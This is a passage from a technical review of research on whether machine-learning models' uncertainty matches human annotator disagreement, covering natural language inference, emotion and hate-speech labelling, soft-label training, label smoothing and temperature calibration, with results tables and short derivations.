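Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) tested this more directly in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*. They trained 24 small BERT models on the full SNLI or MNLI training set. They also took five larger language models, with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, and trained every model separately on each fifth of the data. For 1,000 ChaosNLI items from each source, they averaged the models' predictive entropy within each group and compared it with the entropy of the human votes.

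On SNLI, the rank correlation was 0.39 for the small models and 0.28 for the larger ones. On MNLI, it was −0.01 and 0.13. ChaosNLI's filter narrows the range of disagreement, which usually lowers a correlation, so the figures for the full datasets would probably be higher. But ChaosNLI applied the same filter to both sources, so the filter on its own doesn't explain why the MNLI correlations were so much lower.

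Mickus and colleagues argue that researchers have conflated three things that often share a cause: disagreement among annotators, aleatoric uncertainty, and complexity, which is whatever makes an item hard to classify, such as a need for outside knowledge. An ambiguous sentence can raise all three, which is why many studies have used one as a stand-in for another. However, a sentence that is hard for a model can be easy for people.

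To test the assumption, they compared measures of difficulty that use only a model's output, such as entropy, with measures that also check the output against the majority label. One of these other measures is the probability a model gives to the majority label, averaged over training. On SNLI, the lower that probability was for the small models, the more people disagreed, with a correlation of 0.44. On MNLI the correlation was only 0.11, but that was still better than entropy's.

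Entropy does worse because it is low whenever a model is confident, whether the model is right or wrong. Mickus and colleagues found that items most models got wrong tended to be more disputed. When an item most models got wrong is paired with one most got right, the first is more disputed 67 to 72 percent of the time on SNLI and 58 to 61 percent on MNLI, compared with 50 percent by chance. Confident mistakes therefore give disputed items low entropy, as if they were easy.

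The better measures have limited practical value because nobody can compute them for a new sentence without first collecting votes on it. Mickus and colleagues did not tune each model separately, and they expect more accurate models could show higher correlations.

### Sentiment, emotion and hate speech

Judging whether a comment is hateful or a review is approving depends more on the reader than natural language inference does, which at least has guidelines for what follows from what. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) tested whether better estimates of a model's uncertainty would identify the disputed cases in such subjective tasks. They used Reddit comments with nine emotion labels from the GoEmotions dataset, film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and posts from the social network Gab that annotators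 had marked as hateful or not.

They trained three BERT-style models on majority votes. Besides ordinary training, they tried deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the chosen label to the others equally. The table gives the Pearson correlation between predictive entropy and the entropy of the votes, averaged over the three models.

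| Method | Emotion | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.073 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.216 | 0.167 | 0.084 |
| Label smoothing | 0.155 | 0.135 | 0.046 |

Alies and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles did best. Their results support this for film reviews and, narrowly, for emotion. On hate speech, dropout was slightly ahead, but by less than the variation between models. The ensembles more than doubled the correlations from ordinary training, but the correlations were still low.

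Each text has only about three to six votes, so random error must hide part of the relation but, as with pictures, not all of it. The correlation on hate speech rose to 0.375 when Alies and colleagues trained the same models on the vote shares.

Label smoothing brought the predicted distributions closer to the human ones, with a divergence of 0.084 instead of 0.150 on film reviews and 0.132 instead of 0.208 on hate speech. But it was less useful than the ensembles for identifying which texts people disagreed on. Flattening the predictions has the same effect with images.

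Alies and colleagues tested how well models' entropy identifies ambiguous texts. They called a text ambiguous if the entropy of its votes was above the 60th percentile. Because each text had so few votes, this included nearly every text without a unanimous vote. A model's prediction counted as "ambiguous" if its entropy was above the same percentile. Deep ensembles misclassified 41 percent of texts on average, compared with 44 percent for ordinary training and 51 percent for random guessing. For film reviews, the ensemble's error rate was 39.8 percent, only slightly lower than the 42.8 percent that would result from calling every review unambiguous.

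The methods also disagreed with one another. For one model, Alies and colleagues listed the 100 film reviews with the highest uncertainty under each of the three special methods, and only 18 reviews appeared on all three lists. What predictive entropy measures here depends heavily on the estimation method.

### Three ways to get a distribution from a large language model

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can label a sentence without special training on the dataset. Researchers can read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens for each label, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model what share of people would choose each label.

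The first two methods describe how certain the model is of its own answer, while a stated share is a prediction of how other people will answer. A model could give the same answer every time and still correctly predict that 40 percent of annotators would choose a different one.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turned each ChaosNLI item into a multiple-choice question and gave it to seven openly available reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues recorded the token scores for the answer letters before and after this reasoning.

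Chen and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of how well the models matched people than they may seem, because of how the scores were converted into probabilities. The usual formula, softmax, takes the exponential of each score before dividing by the total, so scores of 20, 18 and 16 become probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Chen and colleagues divided the scores themselves by their total, which gives 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. They chose this method to avoid changing the entropy of the scores artificially. But the scores were typically above 10, and dividing large numbers by their total makes almost any distribution look flat.

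The reported values support this. Before the models reasoned, their average divergence from the human votes was 0.085 on MNLI, 0.134 on SNLI and 0.102 on the explanation task. Squaring the distances that Nie and colleagues found for a uniform guess gives about 0.09, 0.15 and 0.10. If Chen and colleagues left out the square root, as seems likely, their models were barely closer to the human votes than a uniform guess. The figures can't be compared with those from 2020 as evidence of progress.

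Repeated sampling avoids the conversion problem. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, this time with all 28 categories. Each model labelled each comment 40 times, at four temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

The rank correlation between the entropy of a model's 40 answers and the entropy of the human votes was 0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.24 for Qwen3-8B. An older and much smaller network, RoBERTa, reached 0.47 after training on GoEmotions. The gap is large, although RoBERTa's figure is too high if its training data included some of the 2,000 comments.

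The large models also differed from people on comments with a unanimous human label, with an average divergence of 0.31 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Inoshita and colleagues found that models matched people more closely the more openly the words expressed the emotion. For gratitude, the share of a model's answers correlated with the share of people's votes at 0.59 to 0.76 across comments. For approval, which readers more often have to infer from context, the correlation was 0.10 to 0.15.

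*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found in a large comparison that asking a model what share of people would choose each label predicted disagreement better than sampling its answers repeatedly. The data covered hate speech, three yes-or-no questions about emotion, and people's preferences between chatbot answers. The models had 8 to 671 billion parameters, and the prompts included the original datasets' guidelines and told the models to consider why people might disagree.

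For a yes-or-no question, Ni and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes. The variance is highest when people are evenly split. In 95 percent of 120 matched comparisons, a model's stated estimate of p followed the variance of the human votes better than its sampled answers did. Sampling usually predicted the majority label better.

The prompts explain some of this. For the sampling runs, Ni and colleagues asked each model for the most likely human label. A model that did this perfectly would give the majority label every time, so its answers would not vary, however divided people were.

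Even the stated shares tracked human disagreement only moderately. In random samples of 1,000 texts, with no worked examples in the prompt, their correlation with human variance, averaged over model sizes, ranged from about 0.10 for ambiguous emotions to 0.37 for hate speech. DeBERTa, a small network that Ni and colleagues trained on human vote shares, beat the best large model on four of the five datasets. The exception was chatbot preferences, where DeBERTa's correlation was only 0.02 and the best large model's was 0.23.

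### Does reasoning help?

Ni and colleagues also compared two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The second method produced the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, which the researchers paired with ordinary models built on the same base.

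The most disputed texts were those on which at least two annotators dissented and the minority cast between a third and half of the votes. On these texts, the reasoning models' stated vote shares were closer to the human shares than the ordinary models' were in only 18 percent of 50 comparisons. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped, but ordinary models did better in 70 percent of comparisons when the prompt told them to reason step by step before answering.

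That means reasoning itself is probably not what does the harm. The harm also looks smaller in the average errors than in the 18 percent figure. Without worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning models were further from the human shares on all five datasets than ordinary models that reasoned first, but closer on four of the five than ordinary models that answered directly. On random samples of texts, the results for the two kinds of training were mixed.

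Ni and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 40 texts to look for a cause. In 85 percent of cases, the reasoning models focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models considered how people from different backgrounds might react. They suggest that training on problems with a single right answer encourages reasoning models to do this, but they did not test the explanation.

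Chen and colleagues found that after models wrote out their reasoning, their divergence from the human votes fell in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, even though accuracy on MNLI fell for five of the seven models. They then gave each model the reasoning written by every other model. On MNLI, 99 percent of the variation in accuracy came from which model wrote the reasoning, and practically none from which model read it. For divergence, 83 percent of the variation came from the reading model and 9 percent from the reasoning.

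So the text of the reasoning fixed the top answer but had little effect on how the model divided the remaining probability. The flat conversion of scores could make that effect look smaller than it is, because a model whose scores are all high will have a nearly even distribution whatever it reads. Chen and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis with a softened softmax and got a similar result, 77 percent against 13. Many of the chains ended by firmly stating that one option must be correct, which would help the model reading them choose a letter but not estimate how many people would disagree.

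### Predicting the annotators one by one

Another approach is to predict what each annotator would say and add up the predictions. It did well in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. They predicted the distribution of labels in one part of the contest and each annotator's label in the other.

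The three systems with the best overall results each built the distribution from predictions for individual annotators. The winner, Opt-ICL, adapted a large language model to each dataset, then included as many of an annotator's earlier labels in the prompt as would fit. Those labels improved its results substantially, while demographic information such as age and gender made almost no difference. On the two smallest datasets, the BERT-based system twinhter had the best scores, so large models had no clear advantage there.

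Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, and the two smallest datasets each had the same four annotators throughout. A system could do well on those two by learning the habits of four people. That is useful if the same four people will judge the results, but it doesn't show that the system can predict which sentences new annotators would disagree on.

### Measuring uncertainty in explanations

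The contest's natural language inference data came from VariErrNLI, which Chew and colleagues also analysed. It contains 500 ChaosNLI items, each judged in two rounds by four annotators. In *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025*, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) had a large language model write its own explanations and measured how much their meanings varied. One of their examples pairs a passage about a king who "the next year" built himself a palace with the statement that the palace was built in only one year. An explanation for entailment would be that he finished it within the year, while one for neutral would be that he began it that year and may have finished later.

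Their system first asks Llama 3 8B to explain why each of the three labels fits the item, whether or not it does, and draws 128 explanations. A second model, trained to recognise entailment, then compares the explanations and puts two in the same cluster only if each entails the other. Different wordings of one idea thus count as a single meaning. The system computes the entropy over these clusters, known as semantic entropy:

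SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Here P(c | x) is the probability that an explanation for item x falls into cluster c. If all the explanations mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is zero. Other researchers developed the measure to detect invented facts in a model's answers, assuming that invented answers change in meaning between attempts.

The system calculates seven of these scores for each item, one for every combination of the three labels. A small trained network then combines the scores with a numerical summary of the sentences and explanations to predict what share of annotators accept each label.

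The predictions had an average error of 0.31 on the contest's measure, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. Always predicting the commonest distribution gave 0.59. Twinhter scored 0.23, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the organisers ranked the two systems joint first. (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos describe the target as the labels that annotators accepted in the second round, while Leonardelli and colleagues say the contest used the first round.)

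When Staliūnaitė and Vlachos removed the semantic entropy scores, the error on the development data rose from 0.37 to 0.54, a larger increase than from removing any other component, so the scores do carry information about disagreement. But high semantic entropy may not by itself mean that a sentence is disputed, because the system also has Llama write explanations for labels that are plainly wrong, and these will conflict with the explanations for the right labels even on a clear item. The final network has to learn from human labels which patterns among the seven scores matter.

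Filtering out bad explanations may be a simpler way to deal with them. In *EVADE* (2025), a language model writes explanations for the possible labels and then scores their validity. Discarding the low-scoring explanations generally brought the remaining labels closer to the ChaosNLI votes, especially with larger models. The match was best at a cut-off score of around 0.8 and got worse above it.

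### Have larger and newer models narrowed the gap?

In a 2020 comparison on MNLI, the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were one to four percentage points more accurate than the base versions, but their predictions were slightly further from the human label distributions. In 2025, Ni and colleagues found some benefit from size. Larger models predicted the majority label better in 87 percent of their 30 settings and followed human variance better in 73 percent. On the most disputed texts, larger models gave better estimates of the label shares in only 57 percent of settings.

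*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites a study by Madaan and colleagues in which larger models matched human label distributions more closely, but apparently not as closely as two groups of people match each other. In the paper's own tests on mathematical sentences, models spread their answers over the labels less than people did. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a more recent study by Kulmizev and colleagues, in which labels from language models partly reproduced human disagreement, with differences between models.

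Accuracy on the disputed items of ChaosNLI has also barely changed. In 2020, RoBERTa-large scored 79 percent on the SNLI items and 64 percent on the MNLI items. The models that Chen and colleagues tested scored 75 to 78 percent and 61 to 69 percent after reasoning. RoBERTa had the advantage of training on SNLI and MNLI, but accuracy would also level off if many of the remaining errors were on sentences with more than one defensible answer.

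In the tests by Inoshita and colleagues, the commercial models GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were no better than the two small open models at varying their answers where people disagreed. Qwen3-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, came closest of the four to the distributions of human answers. Both commercial models are smaller, cheaper ones, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so we can't tell from the results how closely those would follow human disagreement.

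## Does training on human label distributions make a model's uncertainty follow human disagreement?

Training on human label distributions (soft labels) makes a model's predictive entropy follow human disagreement moderately well, and more closely than training on hard labels does, even on items the model has never seen. Mendes and colleagues raised the correlation between entropy and disagreement for pictures by mixing some human votes into the training targets. Kohli found that the correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.64 on ChaosNLI. Label smoothing and temperature scaling need no extra human labels, but they only make a model less confident overall and do not teach it which items people dispute.

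### Why the loss is lowest at the human shares

Training changes a network's parameters to reduce a loss. For a soft label the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

L = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

As before, p stands for the human shares and q for the model's probabilities. The entropy of the votes, H(p), stays the same whatever the model does, so training can only reduce the KL divergence. The divergence can't fall below zero, because ln x is never greater than x − 1:

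−KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ) ≤ Σ pₖ (qₖ / pₖ − 1) = Σ qₖ − Σ pₖ = 0

The two sides are equal only if qₖ = pₖ for every label, so the loss is lowest only when the model reproduces the human shares. For a picture with an 80-to-20 vote for cat over dog, those are 0.8 and 0.2. With the hard label "cat", the loss is −ln q, where q is the model's probability of cat, and it keeps falling as q approaches 1.

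Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, use this result to argue that where people legitimately disagree, the vote shares are the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. They also claim that the reversed divergence, KL(q‖p), would favour a model that puts all its probability on the top label. This second claim is wrong, at least for a model that can output any probabilities, because the reversed divergence also reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match.

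Training on each vote as a separate hard label has the same effect as training on the pooled votes, whereas keeping only the majority label discards the disagreement. If a training set contains the picture 50 times, with 40 copies labelled "cat" and 10 labelled "dog", the average hard-label loss over those copies is −0.8 ln q(cat) − 0.2 ln q(dog), which equals the soft-label loss.

All this concerns the training items, and a large enough network can reach the lowest loss on those by memorising the votes on each one. Its uncertainty would then follow human disagreement perfectly on those items, even if it had learned nothing about what makes a picture ambiguous. The important test is therefore on held-out items, which the network did not see in training, because it has to predict from their content alone whether people would disagree.

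### Re-annotated digits

Soft labels can also help because collecting more votes corrects some wrong labels. A model trained on the corrected labels may improve even if it learns nothing from the vote shares. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by training the same networks on the original labels, on the majority label from new votes, and on soft labels from those same votes. The majority and soft labels both favor the class with the most votes, so corrected labels can't explain a difference between networks trained on them.

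They used two sets of 28-by-28-pixel images of digits. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ambiguous-MNIST consists of synthetic digits that a generative network produced by blending two digits, with labels drawn from another network's probabilities. The team deliberately picked a mix of easy and hard images, 3,045 handwritten and 2,484 synthetic. They recruited 480 people and collected about six judgments per image.

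To turn the answers into a soft label, they counted each "yes" as 1 and each "unsure" as 0.5, scaled each person's answers to add up to 1, and averaged over people. Someone who answered "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7 would contribute 0.67 for the 1 and 0.33 for the 7. They counted a digit as disputed if the annotators' labels varied at all, which was true of 40 percent of the handwritten digits and 81 percent of the synthetic ones.

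Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks, each with six random seeds. LeNet was the most accurate of the three, and the table gives its average KL divergence from the human distributions on held-out digits.

| Training labels | Handwritten, unanimous | Handwritten, disputed | Synthetic, unanimous | Synthetic, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 2.214 | 0.529 | 1.612 |
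| New majority | 0.175 | 1.661 | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| Soft | 0.181 | 0.669 | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Compared with majority labels, soft labels cut the divergence on disputed digits by 33 to 60 percent for the handwritten set, depending on the network, and by 40 to 47 percent for the synthetic set. On unanimous digits, they made almost no difference for LeNet. LeNet therefore seems to have become less confident mainly where people disagreed, since becoming less confident about everything would probably have made it worse on the unanimous digits.

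The team also correlated human uncertainty with the networks' confidence. They measured human uncertainty as the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once for an image, and confidence as the probability that the networks gave to the image's label, averaged over the last five passes through the training data. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation was −0.62 to −0.71 with soft labels and −0.34 to −0.47 with majority labels. The correlations are negative because confidence falls as human uncertainty rises. For the synthetic digits, one network reached −0.72 with soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and only −0.10 with the original synthetic labels.

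These strong correlations appear to come from the training images. The annotators' "unsure" answers were also part of the soft labels, so a network that only learned its targets would show a strong correlation. The divergence on held-out digits is better evidence that the networks learned something general.

Scoring the same networks against the new majority labels instead of the original ones also raised accuracy on disputed handwritten digits by about 3 points. Training on these corrected labels changed accuracy on those digits by between −0.4 and +1.7 points, and switching from corrected labels to soft labels added 0.9 to 4.9 points. The test set has only around 180 disputed handwritten digits, so 3 points is five or six digits.

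The original labels were much less reliable for the synthetic digits than for the handwritten ones. When people judged the images, the leading label changed for about 33 percent of the synthetic digits and about 3 percent of the handwritten digits. On disputed digits, networks trained on the synthetic labels scored 77 to 88 percent against those labels, but only 54 to 56 percent against people's majority labels. At least with this way of generating images, a digit that is ambiguous to a network is often not ambiguous to people in the same way. Experiments that use synthetic ambiguous images without human votes may therefore provide little evidence about human disagreement.

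Pavlovic and colleagues chose simple digits and small networks on purpose, and they warn against assuming similar results for natural photographs or language.

### Why label smoothing can't replace the votes

Soft labels require paying for extra votes, which label smoothing doesn't need. If people are close to evenly split on disputed items, label smoothing might work nearly as well, since it gives every label some probability. Kohli tested this with DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter language model already trained on hard labels for natural language inference. Kohli trained it further on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others, using five random seeds.

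With smoothing, the target for label k is

tₖ = (1 − α) · 1[k = y] + α / K

where y is the majority label, K is the number of labels, α sets the amount of smoothing, and 1[k = y] is 1 for the majority label and 0 for the others. With three labels and α = 0.3, the majority label gets 0.8 and the other two get 0.1 each. An item with a 98-to-2 vote gets those numbers, and so does an item with a 51-to-49 vote. Every target has an entropy of 0.64 nats, so a model that reproduced the targets perfectly would be equally uncertain about every sentence.

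In practice, a smoothed model is still more uncertain about sentences that are harder for it to classify, but so is a model trained on hard labels without smoothing. The correlation between predictive entropy and human entropy was 0.487 with hard labels, 0.446 to 0.489 across five amounts of smoothing (lowest at the heaviest), and 0.643 with soft labels. If both measures followed a bell curve, the tenth of the sentences with the highest predictive entropy would include about 42 percent of the most disputed tenth with soft labels, compared with 31 percent with hard labels.

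The average KL divergence hides this difference, since flattening alone can reduce it. Kohli therefore divided the test items into thirds by human entropy:

| Training labels | Least disputed third | Middle third | Most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

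Heavy smoothing beat soft labels on the most disputed third of inputs, but only by doing more than twice as badly on the least disputed third. Moderate smoothing gave the same divergence on all three thirds.

The soft-label model learned from the same 100 annotators who supplied the test votes, so it might have picked up their particular habits. To check, Kohli trained new models on the votes of 80 annotators and compared the models' uncertainty with disagreement among the other 20. The correlation was 0.577 with soft labels, 0.425 with hard labels and at most 0.417 with smoothing. All three figures are lower than before, probably because 20 votes give a noisier measure of disagreement, but the gap between soft labels and the other methods is about the same size. The gap was larger for RoBERTa-large, at 0.615 with soft labels and 0.35 to 0.37 with smoothing.

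These results limit a 2022 finding by Wang and colleagues, which Kohli discusses. Wang and colleagues reported that label smoothing and temperature scaling let inference models capture human label distributions without extra votes, and they judged this mainly by overall divergence. In Kohli's results, smoothing also reduced the divergence, but it did not help the model pick out the disputed sentences.

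### How many annotators does it take?

ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item are far more than most projects can afford. Kohli trained new models on smaller random samples of the votes and measured how much of the 100-vote soft labels' improvement over hard labels remained at each sample size.

| Votes per item | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
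| Hard label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Training on labels from about 10 annotators gives most of the improvement in matching the human label distribution, but learning which items are disputed takes 20 to 50. According to Kohli, this is because the divergence depends mostly on the share of the leading label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the shares of the less popular labels, which need more votes. The entropy of 3 votes correlates with the entropy of all 100 at only 0.44, rising to 0.74 for 10 votes and 0.85 for 20.

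Even so, a model trained on three votes per item reached a correlation of 0.569 on new items, higher than the 0.44 for the three-vote entropies themselves. A network can average over many similar sentences, so random variation in the votes on each one partly cancels out. A model can therefore learn something about disagreement even from a dataset with too few votes per item to show which items are disputed.

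The pattern also appeared in DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations, each rated as safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. Training on three votes per conversation gave 90 percent of the improvement in divergence but only 62 percent of the improvement in correlation, which rose from 0.440 with hard labels to 0.771 with 58 votes.

The exact numbers depend on the task. They may also be a little optimistic, because Kohli reduced the votes only for the training items and used all 100 votes per item on a separate set to decide when to stop training. The experiment also kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether a budget for 20,000 votes is better spent on 20 votes for each of 1,000 sentences or 5 votes for each of 4,000.

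### Gains with pictures and text

Singh and colleagues compared soft and hard labels on three datasets: 3,700 texts that people had rated for politeness (about seven ratings each), 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures chosen to cover the whole range of entropy in the human labels, and ChaosNLI. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier on the numerical summaries produced by a large pretrained network, which they left unchanged.

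In their table, soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the human votes by about 20 percent on average. The divergence fell by 32 percent on CIFAR-10H (from 0.596 to 0.406), 13 percent on ChaosNLI (from 0.367 to 0.319), and 16 percent on politeness (from 0.430 to 0.361). Their abstract gives the average as 32 percent, which matches only the CIFAR-10H result. According to the abstract, soft labels also strengthened the entropy correlation by 61 percent.

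The 61 percent average is correct, but the starting correlations vary a lot. On ChaosNLI the correlation more than doubled, from 0.130 to 0.284, but stayed low. It rose by 40 percent on CIFAR-10H, from 0.353 to 0.493, and by 24 percent on politeness. The CIFAR-10H correlations are probably higher than on the full test set, because choosing pictures from the whole range of entropy leaves out most of the clear ones and widens the spread, which usually raises a correlation.

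Singh and colleagues' ChaosNLI result of 0.284 is less than half of Kohli's 0.643. Kohli trained the whole network, starting from one already trained on inference, whereas Singh and colleagues' classifier used general-purpose summaries of the sentences. If those summaries omit the information that makes a sentence ambiguous, no training target can restore it. How closely a model's uncertainty follows human disagreement therefore seems to depend on both the labels and what the network can represent.

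Soft labels had less effect on accuracy, raising it from 51.8 to 55.3 percent on ChaosNLI and making no significant difference on the other two datasets. Even perfect soft labels may improve accuracy only slightly. In *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), classifiers trained on exactly known label probabilities beat those trained on the most likely label at four of five dataset sizes, but by no more than about 1 percent. Their confidence was still close to their accuracy, with an average gap of 1.8 points.

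Singh and colleagues' paper first appeared under the title *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, but in the usual terminology, the uncertainty a model learns from soft labels is mostly aleatoric.

### Why calibrating to majority labels leaves models overconfident

Many developers train on hard labels and then correct the model's confidence with temperature scaling, choosing the temperature T that best fits a separate set of labelled items. Those labels are usually majority votes too. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, explain why fitting T to majority votes makes it too low.

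Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every item in some group, and the model always picks the more popular label. Scored against majority labels, the model is always right, so the best confidence for these items is near 1. But it agrees with a randomly chosen annotator only 70 percent of the time, so the best confidence by that standard is 0.7. The model has one temperature for all items. When that temperature is fitted to majority labels, the disputed items lower it, though they should raise it.

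Tao and colleagues first showed the effect with artificial data in three clusters, where simulated annotators split 70 to 30 on the middle cluster. Fitting the temperature to majority labels gave a value of 0.62, which made the predictions sharper. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percent when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26 to 9.64 percent when measured against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution.

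They then repeated the comparison with real votes. Each figure below is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and how often its answer matched a randomly drawn human vote.

| Dataset and model | No scaling | Scaled to majority labels | Scaled to vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.85 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 |
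| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.45 |

For ResNet-50, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares. More flexible methods did not help when the target stayed the same. Choosing a separate temperature for each picture left a gap of 4.40 points for ResNet-50, and adjusting all the label scores together left 4.46.

The error is largest on disputed items. If a scaled model is 95 percent confident about two pictures, one with a unanimous vote and one with a 60-to-40 vote, its confidence is 5 points too low for the first and 35 points too high for the second. When a model picks the most popular label, its overconfidence is its confidence minus that label's share of the vote, so the overconfidence grows with disagreement unless confidence falls just as fast. Tao and colleagues' proof assumes that confidence is roughly unrelated to human disagreement, which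 is close to true for models trained on hard labels because the correlations are weak. When they grouped test items by the entropy of the votes, the error rose steadily with entropy in all three combinations of dataset and model that they plotted.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of ChaosNLI's two inference parts. In all nine tests, the temperature that best fitted the human votes was higher than the one that best fitted hard labels, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Dogah compared the two temperatures using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the shares of human votes. Using the hard-label temperature made the score worse by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language.

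Dogah attributes the difference between pictures and language to greater ambiguity in language, but the choice of datasets must account for some of it, because only ChaosNLI leaves out the clear items. Dogah also fitted the hard-label temperature to different items and with a different loss, so the comparison changed more than the labels. Tao and colleagues used the same items for both kinds of label, so their estimate better isolates the effect of the labels.

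Calibrating a model takes far fewer votes than teaching it which items are disputed. Tao and colleagues found that using one randomly chosen vote per item gave results within 0.6 points of those from the full vote shares in all eight of their tests, four of which used simulated votes on skin images. One random vote is a poor guide to a single item, but over thousands of items, random votes reflect the average level of disagreement, which majority labels do not, however many people voted. Fitting a single temperature requires only that average.

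A model can be well calibrated in this sense without its uncertainty following human disagreement. Suppose people agree unanimously on half the items and split 80 to 20 on the other half. A model that gives the leading label a probability of 0.9 on every item is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't show which items people disagree on. Temperature scaling has the same limitation because it divides every item's logits by the same number. When Kohli applied it to the hard-label ChaosNLI model, the entropy correlation rose only from 0.487 to 0.491.

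## Do models trained on human label distributions do better when the data change?

In the best-known test, image networks trained on soft labels were one to two percentage points more accurate than networks trained on hard labels, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of picture. Their probabilities also fitted the correct labels much better, though lower confidence alone could explain most of that improvement. There is little later evidence, and results for language vary from task to task.

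### The original experiment

The claim comes from Peterson and colleagues, who collected CIFAR-10H. They argued that a network should learn the probability of each label given the picture, and that human votes estimate that probability better than a single label does. Their derivation covers only new pictures from the same source as the training pictures. But they predicted that the votes would help more as the test pictures became less like the training data, because votes also contain information about which categories resemble each other.

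They trained eight designs of convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier at the time. For each design, they divided the 10,000 pictures into ten parts, trained ten networks on 9,000 pictures each, and averaged the results. The control networks learned from the same pictures with CIFAR-10's official hard labels. Because CIFAR-10H covers CIFAR-10's test pictures, the team tested the networks on the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's training set.

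The other test sets were increasingly unlike the training pictures. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 new pictures from the same source as CIFAR-10, with a similar mix of subtypes. The next set has 210,000 ImageNet photographs from a collection called CINIC-10, which show equivalent categories and are shrunk to the same size as CIFAR-10's pictures. The most distant set is ImageNet-Far, the team's own collection, which includes zebras under "horse" and ibexes and gazelles under "deer".

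| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hard labels | 83.5% | 49.4% |
| Accuracy, soft labels | 84.5% | 51.4% |
| Cross-entropy, hard labels | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Cross-entropy, soft labels | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Cross-entropy here compares the network's probabilities with the official hard labels, and lower is better. Peterson and colleagues found that soft labels improved both measures for every network design on every test set, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some of the gain might come from votes that corrected wrong official labels, as happened with the digits that Pavlovic and colleagues relabelled.

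### Does the benefit grow with the shift?

Peterson and colleagues concluded that training on human label distributions helps more when the data change, because it raised accuracy by 1 point on CIFAR-10 and by 2 points on the more distant pictures in ImageNet-Far. But the networks made about three times as many mistakes on ImageNet-Far, so they had more room to improve. The training removed a smaller share of the mistakes there, about 4 percent (the error rate fell from 50.6 to 48.6 percent), compared with about 6 percent on CIFAR-10 (from 16.5 to 15.5 percent).

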